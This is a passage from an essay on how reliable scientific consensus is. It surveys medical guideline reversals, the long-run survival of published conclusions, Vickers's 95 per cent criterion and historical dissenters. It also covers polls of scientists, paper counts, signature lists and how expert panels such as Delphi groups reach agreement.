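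These groups called a practice established if a guideline recommended it or if doctors used it outside trials, even if only some did. Strong guideline recommendations are closer to a consensus. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) took every class I recommendation, meaning one that says doctors should do something, from 11 American heart guidelines and looked for it in the next edition. According to Internal Medicine World Report, 495 of the 619 were still there, 57 were weaker or reversed, and 67 were missing. Panels may drop a recommendation because it was wrong or because it had become too obvious to print, so they abandoned somewhere between 9 and 20 per cent as mistaken or overstated.

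Recommendations with less evidence behind them were less likely to last. *Opinion based guideline recommendations less likely to stand the test of time* (Shore and Bradley, 2014) reports that the odds of failing to last were about three times as high for recommendations based on opinion as for those based on several randomised trials, and over three times as high for those based on one trial or on observational data. If one in ten of the best-supported recommendations failed to last, about one in four of the others would. So when a panel strongly recommends something, it is useful for a layperson to find out whether it has been tested more than once.

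Stricter definitions give much lower numbers. Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, counted a reversal only if a society advised against something it had earlier recommended and put nothing in its place. They found 11 reversals in 129 guideline topics with more than one edition. Since each guideline contains many recommendations, the rate per recommendation must be even lower. Two of the 11 concerned the same drug, pentoxifylline. An American society had suggested it for severe alcoholic hepatitis based on one trial, then withdrew the suggestion after nine more trials found no benefit. The count excludes recommendations that a society quietly dropped or replaced.

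Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002), in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, collected 474 conclusions about cirrhosis and hepatitis published between 1945 and 1999, and asked six liver specialists whether each was still true. The specialists, who did not know where or when the conclusions had appeared, judged 60 per cent true, 19 per cent obsolete but not false, and 21 per cent false. The half-life, the time after which half the conclusions had become obsolete or false, was 45 years.

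The sample came mostly from the *Lancet* and one leading specialist journal. More than half of it consisted of randomised trials and analyses that pooled them, which make up a much smaller share of the medical literature. Knowledge of liver disease was also changing quickly, since nobody identified any of the hepatitis viruses until the 1960s. A conclusion counted as false if specialists in 2000 thought it was, so any mistake the whole field shared at that time counted as true.

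*Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (Poynard, Thabut and colleagues, 2010) repeated the exercise in 2009 and found that only three of the 285 true conclusions had been overturned. At a steady rate of loss with a half-life of 45 years, about 37 would have been. Perhaps the conclusions that had lasted until 2000 were unusually sound. But the researchers had asked the specialists only to amend the earlier verdicts where necessary, which tends to leave verdicts unchanged. Authors who had reached true conclusions were cited more widely, but after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the studies, an author's citations did not clearly predict whether a conclusion would last.

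Surgery seems to have a similar half-life. The Rheumatologist's *Scientometrics & the Study of Being Wrong* reports that John Hall and Cameron Platell also arrived at 45 years, from abstracts published between 1935 and 1994. (They put the loss at 0.75 per cent a year, which would take about 90 years to halve a set of claims, so the two figures fit together only if claims fall faster as they age.)

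### Why dissenters win less often than accepted claims fall

When a medical practice is overturned, the people who were right are usually those who doubted that it worked. Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe 20 of the reversals they found in detail. In 15, the trial found no clear difference in the main outcome between the practice and the alternative, and the practice did worse in only four. For example, doctors used to put elastic stockings on stroke patients to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of more than 2,500 patients, clots occurred in 10 per cent of those with stockings and 10.5 per cent of those without, and the stockings caused more skin problems and other complications. The result supported people who had called the stockings unproven, but it gave no support to any other theory of how to prevent clots.

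People who doubted these practices were not necessarily dissenters either. Mainstream researchers ran these trials, leading journals published them, and many doctors may have used a practice for years while suspecting it did little. Sometimes both sides are partly right. Regulators approved the lung cancer drugs erlotinib and gefitinib after trials showed a small gain in survival, and later trials found none. Researchers then discovered that the drugs work in patients whose tumours carry particular mutations.

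A specific rival theory is much less likely to be right than the simple claim that the accepted view is wrong. Suppose that 10 per cent of accepted claims are eventually overturned, so that someone who says only that an accepted claim is wrong has a 10 per cent chance of being right. Suppose also that each claim has five rivals, no two of which can be true together. For the cause of a disease, these might be a virus, a toxin, a gene, a vitamin deficiency and an overactive immune system. At most one rival can be right, and only if the accepted claim is wrong, so their chances add up to at most 10 per cent, or an average of at most 2 per cent each. If half of the overturned claims are replaced by something nobody had proposed, the average is 1 per cent.

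These starting figures already include the majority's opinion, because the 10 per cent applies to claims that a field accepts. Someone who starts at 2 per cent and then lowers the figure because most experts disagree counts their opinion twice.

Sceptics have a further advantage over people who promote a treatment. Among the randomised trials in the 2002 liver study, 68 per cent of the conclusions that something did not work or made no difference survived for 50 years, compared with 14 per cent of the positive ones. This favours dissenters who ask for proof, as Marshall's early critics did, over those who recommend a remedy, as Pauling did. Sceptics lose this advantage once several large trials have shown that a treatment works.

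### Vickers's criterion for claims that will last

Some accepted claims are clearly much less likely to be overturned than others. In *What is future-proof science?*, the opening chapter of *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Vickers (2022) proposes that a claim will last if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95 per cent of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. According to Vickers, no claim that met this standard has ever been overturned. His examples include "smoking causes cancer" and "HIV kills immune system cells". He thinks outsiders should apply the rule without trying to assess the studies, so it relies entirely on higher-order evidence.

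The rule's condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a claim can be true when 60 per cent of a field supports it, or when nobody does yet.

David Harker, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Nicola Mößner all asked how diverse a scientific community must be for its consensus to count. In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, Vickers answers that he doesn't have to say, because he can set a high standard and accept that some true claims won't meet it. He uses this standard to exclude nineteenth-century physics, an obvious counterexample, since physicists then agreed on a good deal that relativity and quantum theory later overturned. His reason is that those physicists were a small number of wealthy white men from a few Western countries.

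Excluding the physicists of 1890 saves the rule but shortens its track record, because hardly any scientific community before the middle of the twentieth century could then pass the test. The clean record would cover only some decades, and in the liver study nearly half of the conclusions were overturned within 40 years. The number of claims matters too. If one in ten claims that met the standard were false, 30 such claims would still all survive about 4 per cent of the time, so a clean record from 30 claims would not rule out a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. A clean record from 1,000 independent claims would rule out a failure rate much above 0.3 per cent, but nobody has compiled such a list.

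It's also hard to know which past claims reached 95 per cent, because nobody polled the scientists. In the 1970s most doctors believed that bacteria could not live in the stomach, but it is unclear whether 95 per cent of specialists would have called it a fact. Anyone judging this now knows the belief was false, and may therefore find it easier to remember the few who doubted it. Vickers wants an institute that polls scientists regularly, which would settle such questions for future claims. Until then, he suggests checking whether specialists still debate the claim at their conferences and in their journals.

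Harker also worried that scientists might keep a claim but revise it beyond recognition. Vickers replies that a carefully worded claim can survive big changes in the details. Researchers may learn that smoking causes cancer in some unexpected way, but not that it doesn't cause cancer. This seems right, so the rule is most reliable for modest claims. The claim that contaminated hands spread childbed fever would have outlasted the claim that all childbed fever comes from decaying animal matter, even if obstetricians had agreed on both.

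In *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science?*, the philosopher Mario Alai asks why scientific agreement should be reliable, since scientists may adopt a view because others hold it, or may all have overlooked the true explanation. Vickers's defence rests mainly on the historical record. Alai argues that agreement might track the truth because of successful risky predictions. In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams used Newton's theory of gravity to work out where an unknown planet must be, and astronomers found Neptune within about one degree of that position. A random guess would land that close about once in 180 tries, and Alai concludes that the theory had only a 1 in 180 chance of being false.

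That last step goes too far. The 1 in 180 is the chance that a false theory would succeed by luck, which makes the likelihood ratio about 180. How probable the theory then becomes also depends on how probable it was before. A rival with a 2 per cent chance of being true has odds of 1 to 49. A success of this kind raises them to 180 to 49, or a 79 per cent chance, which is a very large gain but well short of certainty. Alai's final conclusion, that a 95 per cent consensus shows a claim to be at least partly true, is more cautious and easier to accept.

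### How long vindicated scientists had to wait

Dissenters often answer such figures with lists of scientists whom their colleagues mocked and who turned out to be right. In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries on one popular list and thought only about a third fitted that description.

The geologist J Harlen Bretz argued that an immense flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington State, and other geologists scorned the idea for decades. Astronomers ignored Hannes Alfvén's work on electrically charged gas in space for about 30 years. But Svante Arrhenius, who proposed that salts break up into charged particles in water, had trouble only with his examiners. Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the leading chemists of the day, travelled to Uppsala to try to recruit him. Robert Bakker learned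 the idea that dinosaurs were warm-blooded from his professor at Yale. Alexander found no sign that anyone had ridiculed Christian Doppler much.

He estimated that recognition took perhaps ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty. The medical cases roughly fit his estimate, at about 17 years for hand-washing, ten for the bacterial theory of ulcers and less than two for the airborne spread of covid.

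Alexander's check was quick and based largely on short biographies, and Bill Beatty, who compiled the list, published a reply. The check also covers only dissenters who were eventually proved right, so it can show how they fared but not how many dissenters turn out to be right. The list can't include scientists whose correct ideas were ignored and remain unknown, so the real average may be longer than ten years.

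### Comparing the eight cases

If dissenters with rival theories start with a few per cent chance of being right, an outsider needs a way to pick out the promising ones. The table compares the eight cases on four signs an outsider could have looked for, and gives the dates when some of the signs appeared.

| Case | New data or reinterpretation | Risky prediction | Specialists converting | Response to a failed test or awkward result |
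| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semmelweis, hand-washing | New death rates, 1847–48 | Washing would cut deaths; it did | Few before the 1860s | Widened his account of the source in 1847; later defined misfits out of the disease |
| Marshall and Warren, ulcers | New cultures and biopsies, 1982–84 | Killing the bacteria would stop relapses; true in 1988 and in later trials | Many within ten years | Could not infect piglets, so Marshall infected himself |
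| Prusiner, prions | New laboratory tests, 1982 | Mice without the protein would be immune; true in 1993 | Gradual | Critics' question about strains stayed open for years |
| Morawska, covid in the air | Mostly reinterpretation of physics and outbreaks, 2020 | Researchers would find live virus in the air; true later that year | 239 supporters at once, the WHO in stages | Aerosol scientists blamed the samplers, and others then grew live virus |
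| Fisher, smoking | Mostly reinterpretation, 1957–59 | None that he tested | Very few | Said that new facts only repeated the old association |
| Duesberg, HIV | Reinterpretation, 1987 | HIV would not raise haemophiliacs' death rate; false by 1995 | Early sympathisers left | Blamed the clotting concentrates |
| Pauling, vitamin C | New but badly matched comparison, 1976 | Patients in trials would live longer; false in 1979 and 1985 | Very few | Raised a new objection after each trial and ran none himself |
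| Wakefield, MMR | New but falsified, 1998 | Vaccinated children would have more autism; false from 2002 | Ten co-authors withdrew the interpretation | Denied fraud and alleged a cover-up |

New data are a poor guide to which dissenters were right. Pauling and Wakefield had new data but were wrong, and Morawska was right mostly without them. The other columns separate the winners from the losers much better, but anyone filling in the table today knows how each dispute ended, which affects the choice of columns as well as the entries. The eight well-known cases also leave out forgotten dissenters who made one good prediction and were still wrong.

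The cases in the table were much harder to tell apart three years into each dispute. In 1850 Semmelweis had convinced few people and had begun to insist that every case had a single cause. In 1985 Prusiner had no decisive prediction to his credit, and his critics had a good objection about strains. In 1979 only one trial had gone against Pauling, and he had a fair complaint about it. A careful reader comparing the two men at those stages could reasonably have found Pauling more credible than Prusiner.

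An onlooker can check early on whether the idea could fail a test and whether anyone is running that test. Marshall and Warren ran such a test within a few years, but Fisher never did.

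## Surveys of what scientists think

To apply Vickers's rule, researchers must find out whether at least 95 per cent of a scientific community would call a claim a fact. They can poll the scientists, count the papers that support or reject the claim, or look at who has signed a public statement about it. Each method can mislead. A poll's result depends on who replies and how they understand the question. Many papers give no sign of what their authors think about the claim. A signature list doesn't show how many people refused to sign it or never saw it.

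### A poll on the cause of covid

Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, tried out a new kind of poll on a question that scientists regard as settled. In June 2023 they emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries and asked how far they agreed that science has put the viral cause of covid "beyond reasonable doubt". The five possible answers ranged from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and answering took about ten seconds. Most of the emails came from an academic at the recipient's own institution. They received 6,807 replies, a response rate of 33.9 per cent, compared with 7 to 25 per cent in the earlier surveys of scientists that they cite.

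Of those who replied, 93.2 per cent agreed or strongly agreed. About one in fifteen did not endorse a claim that hardly any scientist disputes. The poll's inclusion of people who know little about viruses doesn't explain this, because 93.5 per cent of the physicists agreed.

The group suggest several other reasons. Some scientists follow the philosopher Karl Popper and think that science never puts anything beyond reasonable doubt. One respondent explained that a virus triggers covid but lifestyle and other illnesses also contribute. Others may have picked the neutral answer to avoid giving an opinion, enjoyed being contrary, or carelessly clicked "strongly disagree" because it came first.

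People who took longer to reply were less likely to agree. Of the first 4,505 people to reply, 95.2 per cent agreed. The other 2,302 replies, which came in the second half of the survey, brought the figure down to 93.2 per cent, so only about 89 per cent of the late repliers agreed. The two-thirds who never replied may be more like the late repliers than the early ones. If so, agreement among all 20,085 would be about 91 per cent.

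The oddest result came from CONICET, Argentina's leading public research institution, where only 78 per cent agreed. Vickers and colleagues suspected the wording, since "beyond reasonable doubt" can sound awkward to Argentine scientists. The colleague who sent the invitations had also introduced herself as a philosopher, so some recipients may have thought she was testing their grasp of philosophy. In December 2023 the group emailed 577 scientists there a new statement in Spanish, that scientific evidence shows that a virus causes covid. Of the 143 who replied, 127 strongly agreed, 15 agreed and one was neutral, so over 99 per cent agreed.

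The comparison is imperfect because the second statement is easier to accept and different people may have replied. But it is very unlikely that a fifth of the institution's scientists changed their minds about the virus within six months. Most of the apparent dissent in the first poll must have been about the wording or the context.

### Allowing for noise

If some measured dissent from a settled claim is noise, 100 per cent is the wrong standard for judging a poll. Vickers and colleagues propose using their covid result as the baseline, so a claim that gets about 93 per cent in a similar poll is about as widely accepted as the viral cause of covid. If noise hides 7 in every 100 scientists who agree, the true figure for a claim that gets 84 per cent is 84 ÷ 0.93, or about 90 per cent.

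The calculation works only if both polls have the same amount of noise, and the Argentine result shows how much noise can vary. A baseline for one wording may be useless for another. The group also warn that both polls must be scored the same way, for example by treating neutral answers alike.

The baseline causes a difficulty for Vickers's rule. If 95 per cent of scientists had to endorse a claim in a poll, the claim that a virus causes covid would fail. He could reasonably lower the threshold to allow for noise, or apply it to what scientists would say if they all understood the question as he meant it. Both options require an estimate of the noise, so a layperson can't apply the rule using the poll percentage alone.

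### Polls about life on other planets

The group then turned to astrobiologists, who study whether life exists beyond the Earth. In *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues asked them in 2024 whether such life probably exists somewhere. Two announcements in 2025 let the group poll the same community about specific evidence. In April astronomers reported possible traces on the distant planet K2-18b of dimethyl sulfide or a related gas, both of which are associated with living things on Earth. In September NASA announced that a Martian rock called Cheyava Falls contains spots of a kind that microbes often form on Earth.

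For *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Cowie and colleagues emailed 1,270 astrobiologists 8 days after the first announcement and 13 days after the second. They received 496 replies to the first survey and 424 to the second.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic extraterrestrial life probably exists | 86.6% | 11.5% | under 2% |
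| Extraterrestrial life at least as intelligent as humans probably exists | 58.2% | 31.6% | 10.2% |
| Scientists have probably found ancient life in the Cheyava Falls rock | 15.1% | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| Scientists have probably found life on K2-18b | 6.6% | 28.0% | 65.3% |

Newspapers had quoted both optimists and sceptics about K2-18b, which they could have done whether the field was evenly split or nearly unanimous. The poll showed that believers were a small minority, at 6.6 per cent. Vickers and colleagues call this share "small but meaningful", but some of it may be noise too, since careless answers can produce agreement as well as dissent.

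Neutral answers are hard to interpret because, as Vickers (2026) explains in *Could it be aliens?*, they can come from scientists who think the evidence is inconclusive or from scientists who think the claim is too speculative to judge. Vickers and colleagues turned the answers into probabilities, counting "strongly disagree" as 5 per cent, "disagree" as 25, "neutral" as 50, "agree" as 75 and "strongly agree" as 95. The average confidence was 28 per cent for K2-18b and 41 per cent for the Martian rock. They got similar results from three other conversions, but all of these also counted "neutral" as 50. Treating neutral answers as abstentions and leaving them out lowers the averages to about 20 and 35 per cent. The Martian claim scores higher either way, so the comparison is more trustworthy than the individual numbers.

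High agreement can also rest on little evidence. Nobody has confirmed life beyond the Earth, but 86.6 per cent of astrobiologists think it probably exists. Vickers and colleagues recommend only moderate confidence in that claim, using a scheme from the UN's climate panel that rates evidence and agreement separately. A reviewer thought even moderate confidence was too much, because the evidence was effectively zero. The group replied that indirect evidence counts. But if most astrobiologists are persuaded by the same general argument, such as the enormous number of planets, their agreement is much weaker evidence than 500 independent opinions would be.

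### A question without a consensus

A poll can also show there is no consensus to defer to. In *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024) asked virologists, epidemiologists and a few other specialists how likely it was that covid had passed to people naturally from animals. The average answer was 77 per cent and the median was 90. The average for a research-related accident was 21 per cent. One in five experts gave at least a 50 per cent chance to an origin other than natural transmission, and 51 per cent said that major gaps remained in the research.

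About four in five experts thought a natural origin more likely than not, which many people would call a consensus. But they did not agree on how sure to be, so they lacked the kind of consensus Dellsén defines, in which experts' levels of confidence fall within a margin around a number. A quarter of them put the chance of a natural origin above 95 per cent, and 39 per cent chose the most popular ten-point range, from 91 to 100 per cent. A layperson who hears that "most experts think it was natural" should therefore take the other possibility seriously.

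The survey also had weaknesses. Only 168 of the 1,138 people invited (15 per cent) gave usable answers. If the rest were evenly split, the share who thought a natural origin more likely than not would fall from 81 to 55 per cent. To protect respondents from official pressure, the organisers excluded countries that Freedom House rates "not free", including China, where the first known cases occurred. They also let experts recommend others, and a defender of the survey in the online discussion *Most experts believe COVID-19 was probably not a lab leak* conceded that this could bias the sample. Medical Brief reported that one in three respondents claimed to know a paper that the organisers had invented as a test. That casts doubt on how carefully people answered, and on the finding that experts who knew the literature well gave much the same estimates as those who didn't.

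### Whom to ask

Physicists and health scientists gave nearly the same answers about covid, but scientists' answers about climate change vary much more by field. In a survey published in 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked Earth scientists whether human activity is a significant factor in changing global temperatures. According to Skeptical Science, a website that defends mainstream climate science, 82 per cent of the 3,146 who replied said yes. The figure was 77 per cent among those who were not climatologists and did not publish research, and about 97 per cent among climatologists who actively published.

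Agreement that rises with expertise is stronger evidence than the same average agreement at every level of expertise, because the people who know the data best are the most likely to notice a mistake. But agreement could also rise with expertise because people who doubt a field's main claims never join it. The astrobiology polls offer one test of this in a different field. Astrobiologists were no more likely than other scientists to agree that extraterrestrial life exists (86.6 against 88.4 per cent), although fewer of them strongly disagreed.

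Researchers disagree about how widely to poll. The psychologist John Cook told a reporter for *Science* that including too many kinds of scientist can undermine a survey, according to *Does a distant alien world harbor promising signs of life?* (2026). Vickers replied that a narrow pool can be biased and can miss minority opinions that later become mainstream. A narrow pool also makes the sample small. The 97 per cent in the climate survey comes from 75 of 77 climatologists saying yes, so the true figure could be as low as about 91 per cent by chance alone. Surveys can avoid choosing between a wide and a narrow pool by reporting each level of expertise separately, as Doran and Zimmerman did.

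C-SCOPE's *Centre for Scientific Community Opinion Polling and Evaluation* describes the network that Vickers has set up to run the regular polls he called for. More than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part.

### Counting papers

In 2013, Cook and other volunteers had measured the climate consensus in another way, by counting papers. They read the abstracts (summaries) of 11,944 papers and found that 32.6 per cent endorsed human causes of warming, 0.7 per cent rejected them, 0.3 per cent were uncertain and 66.4 per cent took no position. Cook, BaerbelW and colleagues (2026) summarise the result as 97 per cent of relevant climate papers agreeing that humans are causing global warming. That percentage leaves out the papers that took no position, and would fall to 32.6 per cent if they were included.

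| How silent papers count | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Left out | 97% |
| As agreeing | 99% |
| As not agreeing | 33% |

Leaving out papers that take no position on the cause of warming seems most sensible, because a biologist studying how coral responds to warmer water has no need to restate why the water is getting warmer. The team also asked authors to rate their own papers, and the authors classed only about a third as taking no position. They classed 97 per cent of the rest as agreeing that humans are causing the warming.

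Even a good count measures papers rather than people, so a scientist who publishes forty papers counts forty times as much as one who publishes a single paper. A dissenter whose work journals unfairly reject does not count at all. Vickers and colleagues add that a count covers several years of publications, so it may miss a recent change of mind. Papers may also never state the exact claim at issue, because specialists seldom write down what they all take for granted. Counting papers therefore works best on questions that authors had a reason to address.

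### Signature lists

Signature lists usually omit the number of people who could have signed, which is the figure a reader needs most. The Discovery Institute, an American organisation that opposes the theory of evolution, has gathered signatures from more than 1,000 scientists who doubt the theory. Vickers and colleagues point out that the list includes mathematicians, surgeons and civil engineers. If "scientist" is defined that broadly, the world has at least 10 million scientists, so 1,000 signatures are compatible with 99.99 per cent agreement. Even 10,000 would be compatible with 99.9 per cent.

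The 1,000 names are compatible with the other 9,999,000 scientists accepting evolution, but they don't show that those scientists do, because most people who would sign a list never hear of it. Still, long lists are easy to produce in any large field. Among the 6,807 scientists in the covid poll, about 460 did not agree that a virus had been proved to cause the disease. An organiser who knew their names could have published a long list of them.

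A given number of dissenters counts for more in a small field. Vickers and colleagues accept that 500 dissenting specialists could be very significant, depending on how many specialists there are. Köhler's list of 112 signatures was more informative than most because he had approached a known number of lung doctors.

During the covid pandemic there were two rival lists of signatories. In October 2020 the epidemiologists Martin Kulldorff and Sunetra Gupta and the health economist Jay Bhattacharya, who became director of the US National Institutes of Health in 2025, wrote the Great Barrington Declaration. They argued that lockdowns did serious harm, and that people at low risk should live normally and build up immunity by catching the virus while society protected the old and vulnerable. Less than two weeks later, 80 researchers answered in the *Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum, which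 called the strategy dangerous and said the evidence did not support it.

The Declaration's website eventually reported signatures from about 16,000 medical and public health scientists and 47,000 medical practitioners, against about 7,000 signatures for the Memorandum. But the website did not at first verify signers' identities, and journalists found a "Dr Johnny Bananas" among the names. Even if all 47,000 practitioners were real doctors, they would be less than 0.5 per cent of the world's doctors. The documents also made recommendations, so a signature does not show which facts the signer accepted. Someone could accept the Declaration's view of the harm lockdowns did and still think its strategy too risky.

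In 2022 the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis tested the belief that the Declaration was a minority view among experts by comparing the two documents' signatories in *BMJ Open*. Of the Declaration's 47 leading signatories, 21 (45 per cent) were among the most cited scientists in their fields, compared with 15 of the Memorandum's 34 (44 per cent). But all 34 of the Memorandum's signatories had personal Twitter accounts, compared with 19 of the Declaration's, and far more of them had over 50,000 followers. Ioannidis concluded that both sides included excellent scientists, and that the Memorandum's stronger presence on social media may have made its view seem dominant.

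Critics, including the surgeon David Gorski, objected to Ioannidis's use of the "Kardashian index", which compares a scientist's Twitter followers with their citations. The geneticist Neil Hall had proposed it in 2014 as a joke. Ioannidis was also not neutral, since he had criticised lockdowns and published covid research with Bhattacharya.

A more basic fault is that his comparison can't show how many experts hold each view. Suppose that 500 of a field's 10,000 experts favour one strategy and 9,500 favour the other, and that a fifth of each group are highly cited. The smaller side then has 100 highly cited experts and the larger has 1,900. Either side can fill a list of 40, and the two lists will look equally impressive. Ioannidis also ranked people within their own fields, and the leading signatories came from 30 different ones, so an eminent scientist with no experience of epidemics counted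 as much as an eminent epidemiologist. His figures are good evidence that the Declaration didn't attract only cranks, but they don't show that it wasn't a minority view.

### Dissenters on Twitter

People outside a field tend to overestimate how much its experts disagree. Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, asked climate scientists, university students and graduates to rate expert disagreement about climate change from 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal). In the first of two questionnaires, the climate scientists averaged 1.2, the students 1.7 and the graduates 1.6. The survey's volunteers may not be typical, but one would expect such a gap if the public hears mostly from dissenters.

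Efstratiou and Caulfield (2021), in *Misrepresenting Scientific Consensus on COVID-19*, measured how much attention dissenters received on Twitter. Among living winners of the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine since 2000, they found 25 who had spoken publicly about covid vaccines. Twenty-four supported the vaccines. The exception was Luc Montagnier, who shared the 2008 prize for discovering HIV. Efstratiou and Caulfield then collected tweets from January 2020 to July 2021 that mentioned covid vaccines and any of the 25.

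Montagnier's name appeared in 13,971 of the tweets, and 787 mentioned only the other laureates. The study reports that Twitter amplified dissent by a factor of 426, but that figure compares odds. The odds of a tweet being about Montagnier were about 18 to 1, and an equal share of attention would have made them 1 to 24. He had 95 per cent of the tweets instead of 4 per cent, which is about 24 times an equal share. In the 20 months before the pandemic, he had also had about 4 per cent of the tweets about these laureates, so he was not already the most famous of them.

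Most of the attention to Montagnier came in bursts after he made startling claims. In April 2020 he said on French television that the virus was man-made, and in May 2021 he said that vaccines were creating new variants. Accounts that mentioned the laureates who supported vaccines had many more followers on average than accounts that mentioned Montagnier, but tweets about him got more likes and retweets per follower. So dissenters could still get more than their share of attention even though Ioannidis found that the Memorandum's signatories had more followers.

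The study concerns only one dissenter, and it covers only tweets that named a laureate, which are a tiny part of what people wrote about vaccines. Efstratiou and Caulfield also counted nearly every tweet naming Montagnier as dissent, even if its author was correcting him. When they checked a sample by hand, about one in eight of the tweets they had labelled as dissent were not. The 25 laureates are also a poor sample of vaccine experts, since most won their prizes for other work. Still, the imbalance is easy to understand, because a Nobel laureate who says that vaccines are dangerous is more newsworthy than one who says that they are safe.

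## Consensus statements, expert panels and court rulings

A poll collects the individual views of many experts. A consensus statement is written by a small panel, but readers often take it for the view of the whole field. How well it represents the field depends on who sat on the panel, what evidence the members read and how they voted.

### How a panel reaches agreement

The procedure varies, but most organisers follow roughly these steps:

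1. They choose the questions and the panel.
2. They collect the evidence, ideally in a systematic review, which follows rules fixed in advance for finding and judging studies.
3. The panel members discuss or vote on draft statements.
4. The organisers keep the statements that reach a threshold of agreement and rewrite or drop the rest.
5. They publish the result, sometimes with the votes.

Many panels vote by the Delphi method, which Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Members answer a questionnaire anonymously. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons people gave, and the members vote again. There are usually two or three rounds in all. Because the votes are anonymous, nobody has to contradict an eminent colleague in public.

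Members still learn how the majority voted, though, so agreement can grow because people have heard a good argument or because they have given in. It can also grow because dissenters stop answering. Suppose 30 of 50 members accept a statement in the first round, and 12 of the 20 who reject it don't vote again. Agreement rises from 60 to 79 per cent, though nobody has changed their mind. Many panels would call that a consensus. In 2014 Ivan Diamond and colleagues reviewed 100 Delphi studies and found that the median threshold, among those that used a percentage, was 75 per cent. More than a quarter of the studies never defined consensus.

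The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran consensus conferences from 1977 to 2013 that did not use Delphi voting. For each conference, NIH staff recruited a panel of about a dozen doctors, researchers and members of the public, excluding people who had a financial interest in the question or had already taken a public position on it. Specialists presented the evidence to the panel in open session, and the audience could comment. The panel then drafted its answers, often late into the night, read them aloud on the last morning, revised them and held a press conference. In later years the panel also received a systematic review before the conference.

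A neutral panel can help catch mistakes in what specialists believe. But its members know less about the subject than the specialists do, and they hear only the speakers the organisers invite. If all the speakers rely on the same misleading data, the panel probably will too.

The philosopher Miriam Solomon argued in her 2015 book *Making Medical Knowledge* that the conferences were often held too late. The NIH meant to hold them when there was enough evidence to answer a question but specialists still disagreed, and she found that researchers had often settled the question before the conference took place. The 1994 ulcer conference fits her criticism, because the large trials of antibiotics had come out by early 1993. Late timing is hard to avoid, since evidence strong enough to persuade a neutral panel will usually have persuaded the specialists first.

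A late conference could still inform ordinary doctors, but Jacqueline Kosecoff and colleagues at RAND reported in 1987 that the early conferences had mostly failed to change what doctors did. Some conferences dealt with unresolved disputes. The last one, in March 2013, considered a new test for diabetes in pregnancy that the American Diabetes Association had already endorsed. The panel advised against adopting it because it would roughly triple the number of women diagnosed, and nobody had shown that they would benefit.

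### The evidence behind the advice

Even a panel whose members all agree may have little evidence for its advice. In 2019 Alexander Fanaroff and colleagues examined 2,930 recommendations in the current guidelines of the two main American heart societies. Only 8.5 per cent were based on several randomised trials, and 41.5 per cent were based on expert opinion, case studies or customary practice. The rest had intermediate evidence, such as a single trial. The share with the best evidence had not grown in ten years, although doctors test heart treatments more than most others.

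Much of this advice is probably sound, because some recommendations, such as asking a patient with chest pain about the pain, don't need a trial to support them. But recommendations based on opinion are less likely to last than those based on several trials. Most guidelines print a grade of evidence beside each recommendation, and a layperson can learn more from the grade than from the panel's agreement.

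Panels can also read the same studies and reach different conclusions. Bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics and can linings, weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen. In 2010 Anna Beronius and colleagues compared ten official and expert assessments of its risks. The conclusions ranged from no risk at all to a risk for the whole population. The assessors disagreed mainly about which studies to trust. Large studies that followed standard testing protocols generally found no harm at low doses, while many smaller university studies, which looked for subtler effects, found harm.

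In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut the amount of bisphenol A it considers safe to consume each day from 4,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reviewed the evidence and proposed 200 nanograms. The two bodies did not resolve their disagreement. An official who had read only one of these opinions would not have known that another competent body had reached a figure a thousand times higher or lower. European Union law requires the food authority and a body that disagrees with it either to resolve the difference or to publish a joint account of it.

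### Who sits on the panel

Organisers can make agreement more likely by choosing people who already agree. Kasper Kepp, John Ioannidis and colleagues (2024) called this "panel stacking". Their example was a Delphi statement on how to end the covid pandemic as a public health threat, which Jeffrey Lazarus and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2022. Its panel had 386 members from 112 countries and territories, with a core group of 40. Kepp and colleagues found that at least 35 per cent of the core group had campaigned for eliminating the virus, and that hardly any of them had declared this as a conflict of interest. They proposed that panels should always start from a rigorous review of the evidence, and that members should disclose advocacy as well as financial interests.

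Even partial stacking can have a large effect. Suppose 60 per cent of a field supports a statement, the panel has 20 members, and the organisers require 80 per cent agreement, or 16 votes. The table gives the probability that the panel declares a consensus if all members vote according to their existing views.

| How the organisers fill the 20 seats | Chance of a declared consensus |
| --- | --- |
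| All at random from the field | 5% |
| 5 known supporters, 15 at random | 22% |
| 10 known supporters, 10 at random | 63% |
| 15 known supporters, 5 at random | 99% |

In the last row, the panel would almost certainly declare a consensus whether or not the field had one, so a reader can learn practically nothing about the field from the declaration.

In the covid panel's defence, people who know a lot about a subject often have strong views on what to do about it, and may hold them because of the evidence. A rule against advocates would exclude many of the best-informed people, a loss the NIH accepted for the sake of neutrality. The campaigners were also a minority of the core group, and a much larger panel voted on the statements. Several of the critics, including Ioannidis, had opposed strict covid measures, so a panel of critics would have leaned the other way.

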